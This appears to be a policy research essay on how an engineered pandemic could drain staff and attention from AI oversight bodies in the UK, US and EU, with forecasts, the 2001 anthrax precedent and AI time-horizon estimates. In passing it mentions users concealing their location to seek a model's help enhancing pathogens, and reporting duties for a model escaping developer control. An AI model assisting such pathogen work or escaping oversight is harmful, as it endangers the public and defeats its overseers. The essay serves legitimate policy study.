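The medical emergency need not last longer than it did with COVID-19. In the scenario, a vaccine arrives 13 months after the first cases, and the first COVID-19 vaccines took about a year. But investigators find that the group had drafted a plan to revive and modify the 1918 influenza virus. If officials feared a second release, they could not relax when infections fell. Public attention to COVID-19 in Britain fell sharply within a year of its peak, and fear of another attack could well have kept attention higher.

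Security agencies would also be much busier than in 2020, when health departments led most of the response. AI oversight depends on these agencies for help with more than biological risks. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Our Research Agenda* says it works with the National Cyber Security Centre to identify how criminals or hostile states could use AI in cyberattacks. Even if the institute kept its cyber evaluators, they could lose the partners who tell them which threats to test for.

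Secrecy would make it harder to find replacements. Usually only people with security clearance can see evidence from a criminal or intelligence investigation. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, a job advertisement from 2026, says that the higher of its two clearances typically requires around ten years of residence in the UK. A government could not quickly fill such a post with a virologist from abroad. Legislators would also find it harder to ask who had stopped doing their usual work if the answer was classified.

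No planned second release would follow an accident, but the laboratory or government responsible would have a reason to hide what happened. Even without concealment, the first facts can be unclear. Alexander (2026), in *Top Forecasters On The Plague*, describes the death that autumn of a technician at a Siberian laboratory, reportedly from plague. The forecasting group Sentinel put the chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next 12 months at 0.7 percent. It also noted that she might have died of another disease unrelated to her work. Nothing in the account suggests an engineered pathogen, but officials would face the same uncertainty early in an outbreak that did involve one.

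### The anthrax letters

The closest precedent that a modern government has faced was very small. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* (2010). Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the outbreak ended once people were no longer being exposed to the spores.

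An aide to Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, opened one of the letters on 15 October. Two days later, after officials learned that 31 people on Capitol Hill had been exposed, most of the Capitol complex shut down. Fire Engineering's *House Office Buildings Shut Down after 31 Cases of Anthrax Exposure Confirmed* (2001) reported that the House would not meet again until 23 October, while the Senate chamber stayed open. Several office buildings reopened about a week after the shutdown (Congressional Record, 2001).

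The Hart building, which housed the offices of 50 of the 100 senators, did not reopen until 22 January 2002, according to *Congressional Report, January 22* (2002). That was 97 days after it closed. In November, two more Senate buildings closed for a weekend after investigators found another letter in a barrel of quarantined mail (Fox News' *Senate Office Building Remains Closed Following New Anthrax Threat*), although that letter had probably been in the post for weeks.

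The disruption did not stop legislation, although Harry Reid, then the second most senior Democrat in the Senate, complained that the efficiency of government had been "really damaged" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Sorry about the smell, but at least the vents are clean*). House education staff moved into borrowed offices at GAO and kept working on a school reform bill (Education Week (2001)). President Bush signed it as the No Child Left Behind Act two weeks before the Hart building reopened. The bill had little to do with anthrax, so its enactment counts against crowding out, though both chambers had already passed versions of it before the summer.

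The investigation lasted until February 2010. The FBI, postal inspectors and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began it together, according to the National Academies. The US Department of Justice gives the size of the task force as roughly 25 to 30 full-time investigators, who carried out more than 10,000 interviews and 80 searches. If the team stayed that size for the whole period, the work took about

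27.5 investigators × 8.3 years ≈ 230 working years

That is a large effort for 22 victims, but it used a tiny share of federal law enforcement. A search for attackers would therefore take few people away from other oversight, unless it needed rare specialists.

The response to an engineered pandemic would probably need virologists, but investigators might also treat some of them as suspects. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) covers two scientists who had worked at the same Army laboratory and were investigated over the 2001 anthrax letters. Investigators suspected Steven Hatfill for years before clearing him. They then concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher who had earlier helped them analyse the evidence. He died in 2008, before he could be tried. After an engineered pandemic, investigators might spend months ruling out virologists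 whom hospitals, vaccine developers and AI evaluators needed.

The laws that followed mostly dealt with dangerous pathogens and the response to them:

| Date | Law | What it did about biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | Made it a crime to hold biological agents without a peaceful justification |
| June 2002 | Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act | Required laboratories holding dangerous pathogens to register |
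| July 2004 | Project BioShield Act | Provided $5.6 billion for vaccines and treatments, and created the emergency use authorisation |

The government also set up its biosecurity board in 2004. Attention to biological weapons evidently lasted long enough to produce institutions, some of which mattered in 2020. Congress quickly passed criminal penalties but took eight months to require registration and almost three years to fund the medicines.

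The 2001 anthrax letters show little about how a pandemic would affect attention to other issues. They arrived within weeks of the attacks of 11 September, which had already changed the priorities of Congress and the FBI, so nobody can separate the two effects. Most of the lost office time was due to the closure of contaminated buildings. Hospitals had few patients to treat, schools stayed open, and the government did not have to support millions of people who had lost their income.

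### Whether AI played a part

If AI had no visible part in the pandemic, AI oversight would be a crisis-remote issue and would probably lose attention. Ministers would have less time for new AI rules, and journalists would have less room to report a worrying test result. Like European Commission officials in spring 2020, ministers would still talk about AI, but mainly as a tool against the virus. In the Munich scenario, AI tools speed up work on the vaccine.

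If AI had helped to make the pathogen, attention to AI should rise. Attempts to misuse AI have already had a milder form of this effect. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, writes that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These attempts added to the debate about whether to slow AI progress in general, so concern about biology can spread to other risks from AI.

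Most of the new effort would probably still go to biological misuse, just as the laws after 2001 concentrated on pathogens. After the exercise, Severance and colleagues recommended that governments fund research on safeguards for biological AI tools and set up AI safety institutes whose missions include biology. Tests of whether a model can help someone alter a virus do not cover whether it deceives its developers. The fictional attackers also used specialised software, such as a tool that predicts protein structures. Regulating such software would require different tests and affect many university laboratories.

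Total oversight capacity would therefore probably fall in the first months. It could later rise above its pre-pandemic level, but little of the increase would go to misalignment.

Investigators might need a long time to learn which case applied. In the scenario, authorities identify the group within four weeks and find its files, but the anthrax investigators took years to settle on a suspect. AI models are now so widely used that almost any suspect will have consulted one about something, and investigators would have to work out whether it made a difference. Until then, AI companies could argue that their products played no part in the attack, and critics could assume that they did.

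### AI evaluators who know biology

The biosecurity board stopped meeting for two years because its members had the skills that COVID-19 required. Few people in AI oversight have those skills, but those who do are concentrated in a few teams.

At the UK institute, the obvious candidates are in the Chem-Bio team, which tests whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The team had around 20 people in July 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead, Chem Bio*. The whole institute has more than 100 technical staff. The team includes software engineers as well as virologists and bacteriologists, so probably well under 20 of its members had useful medical or laboratory skills. The institute planned to expand the team's work greatly in 2026 and 2027.

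These people also have close links to the agencies that would lead a response. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* describes joint technical work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Ministry of Defence and its science laboratory. The institute welcomes applicants who have worked at these organisations, which could easily ask for their former staff back.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. When the department renamed it in June 2025, it told the centre to focus on risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, and to work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments. Its biological evaluators would face the same competing demands on their time as their British colleagues. Because the centre's mandate is narrower, losing them could affect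 a larger part of its work.

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the bloc's AI law for the most capable models, is less exposed. Its staff include many lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and only one of the six units the European Commission lists, "AI in Health and Life Science", has an obvious connection with medicine. About 40 of the office's 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and some of them may know about biological risks. The European Commission (2026) expects to offer about 40 enforcement jobs in 2027, for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals.

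| Body | People the emergency would probably need first | People it would probably need less |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Biologists in the Chem-Bio team; staff with experience in health or defence agencies | Researchers on alignment, control and human influence |
| US CAISI | Evaluators of biological and chemical risks | Specialists in software and technical standards |
| EU AI Office | Health and life science unit; any biological risk specialists in the safety unit | Lawyers and compliance staff |

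Staff at an AI regulator may have pandemic experience that their job titles don't show. Jan Brauner, one of the Oxford AI researchers who turned to COVID-19 in 2020, later became the first member of the AI Office's safety unit, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. As the title suggests, the office has had trouble recruiting, so it would struggle to replace someone with that experience.

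The shortage of biological evaluators would be worst if AI had helped the attackers. Governments would then want more biological testing of models just when the few people who can do it were also needed to study the virus, advise investigators and help hospitals.

### How likely such a pandemic is

The best-known forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. They asked how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI models reached particular levels of ability, or if governments and companies adopted particular safeguards. They reported the median, so a few extreme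 answers had little effect.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert's first estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

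Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implies a current risk of 1.5 percent, though the experts may have assumed that a model with such a high score would also be very helpful in a laboratory.

A later trial tested that directly, with models available in the summer of 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The share who completed all three core tasks was 6.6 percent among those who could use only the internet and 5.2 percent among those who could also use AI models. If the groups were about equal in size, those shares represent five people and four people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate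 benefit from AI.

Parry and colleagues asked 77 experts and superforecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. They surveyed 65 of them again after showing them a trial's result, and the median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The middle half of the initial forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range that became much narrower once participants had seen the result and one another's answers. This agreement is reassuring only if the trial still applies, and AI models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

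GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, using a simple model that combines past cases, expert judgement and the frequency of similar events.

| Source | Event | Baseline, per year | With strong AI assistance, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
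| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3%, then 0.2% | 0.7% if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed |
| GovAI | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% |

The two survey baselines include whatever help from AI the participants already expected by 2028, so they are not forecasts for a world without AI. The differences between the columns also don't isolate the effect of AI, because someone told to imagine a very capable model may imagine other changes too.

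A different method can give much higher numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Spread evenly, 10 percent over five years is

1 − 0.9^(1/5) ≈ 2.1 percent a year

But the study counted losses above $100 billion as catastrophic and put weapons and cyberattacks in the same category. A large cyberattack could meet that threshold without making anyone ill, so this result is weak evidence about pandemics.

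An annual range of 0.2 to 1.5 percent seems fair for a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths. If the risk stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be between

1 − (1 − 0.002)^10 ≈ 2 percent

and

1 − (1 − 0.015)^10 ≈ 14 percent

An engineered pandemic as disruptive as COVID-19 must be less likely than that. The surveys include natural pathogens that escape from laboratories, as well as outbreaks far smaller than COVID-19. GovAI equates its increase in risk with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of

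12,000 / (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million deaths

per epidemic, about a tenth of the toll of COVID-19 in its first two years. An attack of that size might disrupt legislatures less than COVID-19 did but still occupy the security agencies and biologists on whom AI evaluators depend.

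## How much AI oversight could be lost, and for how long

As of December 2026, AI oversight depends on a few small public bodies, some new state and European laws, and much voluntary cooperation from developers. In a pandemic, company reporting duties would mostly continue, government testing would shrink, and legislators would probably delay new laws.

### Who checks advanced AI now

The US testing centre was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). For the 2026 financial year, Congress gave its parent agency, NIST, at least $55 million for AI work, including up to $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. In April the administration hired a director for the centre and dismissed that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down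 as CAISI Director* (2026), and the head of NIST has run the centre since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has also stopped publishing its findings on AI systems, prompting questions from Congress in August.

The UK's institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the American centre's. In October the British government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Of the three main bodies, only the EU's AI Office can compel a developer to cooperate.

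| Body | Money | Staff | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISSI | Up to $10 million in 2026 | Small; no permanent director | None; testing is voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year, plus a new £120 million | More than 100 technical staff | None; testing is voluntary |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | About 140, of whom about 40 work on safety | Can demand information, evaluate models and propose fines |

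Another American agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, enforces limits on exports of advanced AI chips. It has $235 million for all its work, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, and it controls many other technologies too.

### Duties that continue without a new decision

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state law requires, according to Morrison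 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These duties fall on companies, so they would continue in a pandemic unless someone suspended them. But officials still have to read the reports. In California, companies report incidents, such as an AI model escaping its developer's control, to the Office of Emergency Services. That office also coordinates the state's response to disasters, so it would be one of the busiest in the state during a pandemic.

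The EU AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were originally due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them to December 2027 at the latest. It proposed this delay of up to 16 months without a pandemic, whereas COVID-19 probably delayed the original proposal for the Act by three months at most.

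| Measure | What continues by itself | What needs staff or a new decision |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published frameworks; incident reports | Reading reports; deciding to sue |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, from January 2027 | Setting up enforcement; imposing fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Acting on the auditors' findings |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, risk assessment and incident reports | Investigations, model evaluations and fines |
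| US and UK model testing | Nothing | Access to models, testing and publication |
| US chip export controls | The need for a licence | Enforcement; closing new loopholes |
| US federal bills | Nothing | Votes in both chambers and a signature |
| A G20 agreement on AI | Nothing | Negotiation between national leaders |

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is law. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. A separate bill would give the testing centre a permanent basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security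 center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill authorises $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

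The British government also wants an international agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). He hopes for a G20 deal in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Such a deal would depend on the attention of about 20 governments, and a pandemic would occupy all of them at once.

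### What each cause could take away

Nobody has measured how these bodies would cope with a pandemic, but we can use the COVID-19 record to make rough low and high estimates for each of the four causes of lost oversight. The estimates below are for the first year of a pandemic about as disruptive as COVID-19.

Lost attention would harm new laws most. In 2020 it probably delayed the EU's AI proposal by between two weeks and three months, and the Danish parliament passed about 41 percent fewer laws on subjects other than COVID-19. In a reasonable low case, an AI law would therefore be delayed by a few weeks. In the high case, it would miss a whole legislative session and lose a year, as many American state bills did.

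Routine testing needs fewer senior decisions, though the American centre is more exposed than the others. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Kratsios's office was also responsible for the new rules on dangerous pathogen research, and it missed its deadline for them by more than ten months even though there was no emergency. After an engineered pandemic, the officials supervising AI tests would also have to deal with the biological rules and a possible attack.

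Biologists would be reassigned first. They make up well under a fifth of the UK institute's technical staff, so most of its work could continue even if they all left. But testing for biological risks might nearly stop, and the US biosecurity board's 25-month pause shows that such a gap could last more than two years. The American centre could lose a larger share of its output because its mandate is narrower. Illness and caring duties would also reduce the staff of all three bodies, and in a pandemic more severe than COVID-19 they might reduce it more than reassignment would.

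Britain is creating an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive £100 million to detect and track biological threats with AI, according to HM Treasury. The lab may compete with the institute for the same staff in normal times. In a pandemic, it might protect the institute's testing teams, because the government could turn to the lab first for biologists who know AI.

Closed borders would have little effect on remote testing but more on chip controls, because American officials visit foreign buyers to check that chips have gone where the exporter said. The FDA did 94 percent fewer foreign inspections in 2021 than in 2019, and checks on chips could fall as far. Officials could still write new export rules from home, like the one the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 to close a loophole in its chip controls (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026).

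Deliberate relaxation is the hardest cause to predict. In 2020 the EPA's lenient policy on pollution reports applied for five and a half months, and CMS suspended routine nursing home inspections for about five months. California's governor can suspend regulatory laws during a declared emergency, and Gavin Newsom used emergency powers to relax several legal deadlines that year. Relaxing voluntary testing would be even easier. In August 2026 the White House finished its framework for testing advanced models but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If officials stopped applying it, people outside government might not find out for months.

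The table turns this record into rough judgements about the share of routine oversight each body would lose.

| Cause | US centre | UK institute | EU AI Office | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moved | 5–30% | 0–10% | 0–20% | About a year |
| Staff reassigned or ill | 10–40% | 5–30% | 5–15% | One to two years, or longer if people resign |
| No travel or entry | 0–5% | 0–5% | 0–5% | One to two years |
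| Rules relaxed on purpose | 0–25% | 0–10% | 0–25% | About five months |
| All four together | 15–70% | 5–46% | 5–52% | |

The upper figure of 25 percent for relaxed rules would result from suspending half of a body's work for half a year. The combined loss is smaller than the sum of the four, because an evaluator who has left for a hospital cannot also lose time to a travel ban. It comes from multiplying the shares that remain. For the UK institute's high case, that is

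0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.54

so the institute would keep about 54 percent of its normal output and lose 46 percent.

The high cases are within the range of what happened in 2020 and 2021, when OSHA's inspections fell by half and the FDA's drug factory inspections fell by 78 percent at their lowest. The low cases resemble what happened at NIST, which delivered its AI risk framework almost on time, in January 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute is probably nearer its low case than the American centre is, because it has more money, more staff and stronger government support. But it describes itself as a directorate of a government department, so ministers could reassign its staff without asking Parliament.

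Recovery would take longest where people resigned, as the FDA's vacancies showed. An AI company can pay an experienced evaluator far more than a government salary, so a government testing team might have even more trouble hiring replacements than the FDA did.

### What a delay costs in AI progress

A delay of a few months matters more now than in 2020 because AI is improving faster. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure of this improvement called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. They found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was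 about 3.6 months by November 2026. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

The number of doublings during a delay of m months is

n = m / 3.6

and the time horizon grows by a factor of 2ⁿ.

| Delay | Doublings | Growth in time horizon | Horizon at the end, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.1 | 1.1 times | 30 hours |
| 4 months | 1.1 | 2.2 times | 58 hours |
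| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times | 270 hours |
| 25 months | 6.9 | 120 times | 3,300 hours |

The EU's AI proposal came 111 days late. At today's pace, that is almost exactly one doubling in the length of tasks AI models can complete, and at the older pace it was about half of one. A pause as long as the biosecurity board's would have spanned between three and four doublings at the older pace, or growth of about 12 times, and would span about seven now. After a pause that long now, returning evaluators would find models that could do in one run what takes a person well over a year, but their tests would have been written for models that could manage a few days of work.

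Ordinary political delays look just as serious when measured in doublings. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it tomorrow, five doublings would come first.

The figure for four months needs only a modest extension of the current trend. The figure for 25 months is more doubtful because it assumes that the trend will hold until January 2029. By then, AI would have to complete tasks that take people 3,300 hours, far longer than any METR has been able to time people doing. Small errors in the doubling time also compound over seven doublings. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however the analyst treated uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. But if the doubling time were 10 percent shorter or longer than 3.6 months, growth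 over 25 months would be about 210 times or 80 times, respectively.

The same analysis found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. That is slightly more than one doubling, so the uncertainty in today's horizons is about as large as the amount they would grow during a four-month delay.

Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal increases in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rose fairly steadily outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes. This is some reassurance about the next doubling, but it is little guide to tasks that take a year.

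Progress could be faster than the trend. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. If that feedback became stronger, there could be many more than seven doublings in 25 months.

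Progress could also be slower. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks shortages of computing power might still slow progress later, although the recent acceleration rules out the strongest version of that view. A more basic doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's was growing more slowly than extrapolated. If Naam is right, evaluators returning after two years would still face a considerable change, but a much smaller one than the table implies.

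### The chance of a pandemic in the critical years

A pandemic can weaken AI oversight only if it comes while the oversight matters. Suppose there is a critical period of T years in which governments most need to test and control AI, and an engineered pandemic has probability h of starting in any one year. The chance that at least one starts during the period is

1 − (1 − h)^T

The forecasts described earlier support values of h from about 0.2 to 1.5 percent for an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths, so the last column is probably too high for a pandemic as disruptive as COVID-19.

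| Critical period | h = 0.2% | h = 0.5% | h = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 years | 0.4% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| 10 years | 2.0% | 4.9% | 14.0% |

Forecasters disagree about T. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. On that view, the critical period may have already begun and could end within a year or two. Someone who shares Naam's doubts might set T at ten years.

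T turns out to matter less than it seems. A longer period makes a pandemic more likely, but the disruption then takes up a smaller part of the period. Suppose a pandemic disrupts oversight for two years and halves it during that time, and h is 0.5 percent. The expected share of all oversight lost over a five-year period is

2.5% × (2/5) × 50% = 0.5 percent

and over ten years it is

4.9% × (2/10) × 50% ≈ 0.5 percent

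The five-year figure rises to 2 percent with a pessimistic h of 1.5 percent and a loss of 70 percent, and falls to 0.02 percent with an h of 0.2 percent and a loss of 10 percent lasting one year. These estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, but even the higher one is small. The American centre lost two directors and stopped publishing reports within a year without any pandemic, so ordinary politics is a much more likely cause of weak oversight than a pandemic.

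Averages don't show how badly timed a pandemic could be. The survey evidence suggests that very capable AI would make an engineered pandemic more likely, and very capable AI is also what governments most need to test. The risk of a pandemic and the need for testing would therefore tend to rise together, so treating h as constant underestimates their overlap. A pandemic that began shortly before the critical period could also still be tying up staff when that period started. If the disruption lasts two years and the critical period lasts one, an outbreak at any time in a three-year window could do damage, which roughly triples the chance compared with counting only outbreaks during the critical period. The estimate of h also excludes natural pandemics, which would do much of the same harm.

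### Whether AI development would slow too

COVID-19 gives little reason to expect that a pandemic would slow AI developers as much as the people checking them, so oversight could fall behind. Stanford's AI Index reported that corporate investment in AI rose by 40 percent in 2020, to about $68 billion. Acquisitions accounted for much of that increase, but private investment roughly doubled in 2021. The pandemic may even have helped AI investment, because interest rates were very low and lockdowns increased demand for online services.

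Chip sales grew as well, despite a worldwide shortage that stopped production at some car factories. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, launched its A100 chip in May 2020. The company's sales to data centres rose from $3.0 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2020 to $6.7 billion the next year and $10.6 billion the year after. Part of the first increase came from its purchase of the networking company Mellanox, but sales also grew by more than 50 percent in the second year.

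AI companies kept making progress during the pandemic. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won a major scientific competition in November 2020. In 2021 OpenAI released Codex, which writes computer code, and DeepMind finished a language model larger than GPT-3. GPT-3 itself, published in May 2020, is little evidence either way, because OpenAI must have done most of the work before the lockdowns. The seven-month doubling time that Bloom and colleagues calculated also covers the pandemic years. Their data include too few models from that time to show a slowdown of a few months, but would probably show a lost year.

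A much deadlier pandemic could slow AI more than COVID-19 did. Chip factories need technicians on site, data centres need builders and electricians, and investors might withdraw. Shortages of memory chips and electrical equipment already limit new data centres, so even a short interruption could cause serious delays. But AI now does a growing share of AI research, so developers depend less on healthy staff than they did in 2020.

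The amount of checking for each unit of AI progress changes by a factor of

(1 − share of oversight lost) / (1 − slowdown in development)

In the UK institute's high case, if development slowed by 20 percent, the result would be

(1 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.68

which is a loss of about a third instead of nearly half. Development would have to slow by the full 46 percent to cancel the loss. Something close to that is conceivable in the Munich scenario, with its 60 million deaths, but nothing like it happened in 2020 or 2021.

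### Whether AI could do the missing work

Evaluators already use AI to write code, run tests and read results, so a short-staffed team could do more than a team of the same size could in 2020. AI has been much less useful for deciding what to test. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This limit may not last long. According to the same report, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

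How much AI would help depends on which hours it saves. In the earlier example, an office left with 20 virologist hours a month could finish two safety reviews instead of ten. If AI did all the other staff's work, the office would still finish only two. If AI instead halved the virologist's part of each review, from ten hours to five, it could finish

20 / 5 = 4 reviews

which is twice as many but still 60 percent fewer than before. AI would have to cut the expert's time to two hours a review to make up the whole loss.

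That may be possible for tests that an expert has already designed, since rerunning them takes little judgement. It is less likely for a new kind of model or a surprising result. The checks would also be less independent, because a government with no spare experts would have to trust an AI company's model to help check other models, perhaps including that company's own.

Outside organisations could fill part of the gap. In October 2026 Scale AI published a test of chemical risks produced in partnership with the American centre, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. A company can keep such a test running while government chemists are busy elsewhere. But it cannot see classified evidence about an attack unless its staff have clearance, and it has no authority to delay a release.

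### How much there is to lose

Losing half of existing oversight does little harm if that oversight does little to reduce the risk from AI. This argument has some merit, especially in the United States, where testing is voluntary. In September 2026 President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News reported that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. Even evaluators with good access face limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

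The technical basis of oversight is weak too. An evaluator can tell a government that a model is dangerous without being able to make it safe. In a letter of 29 November, the UK institute told Burnham that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that how far this will go is "highly uncertain" (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). It also warned that current safety methods have significant limitations and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times).

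The harm from losing oversight depends on how much that oversight reduces risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic AI accident over some period is 10 percent without oversight and 8 percent with good oversight. Losing half of that oversight would raise the chance by one percentage point, to 9 percent. If oversight lowered the chance only to 9.8 percent, losing half of it would add 0.1 points. If a pandemic would cause this loss and has a 1 percent chance of occurring in the period, the expected increase is 0.01 points in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

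But weak oversight can supply information that leads to stronger rules. Although the institute's letter had no legal force, the prime minister read from it to a parliamentary committee the day after it arrived. In a pandemic, the institute could probably still write such a letter, but it might wait weeks for an answer.

Most of the AI oversight that a pandemic could take away does not exist yet. Illinois's audits start in 2028, the EU's new enforcement staff arrive in 2027, and Congress has not settled the American centre's budget or legal status. If a pandemic kept the G20 from agreeing on AI in 2027, its leaders would normally not meet again for a year. At the current pace, AI time horizons would double more than three times in that time.
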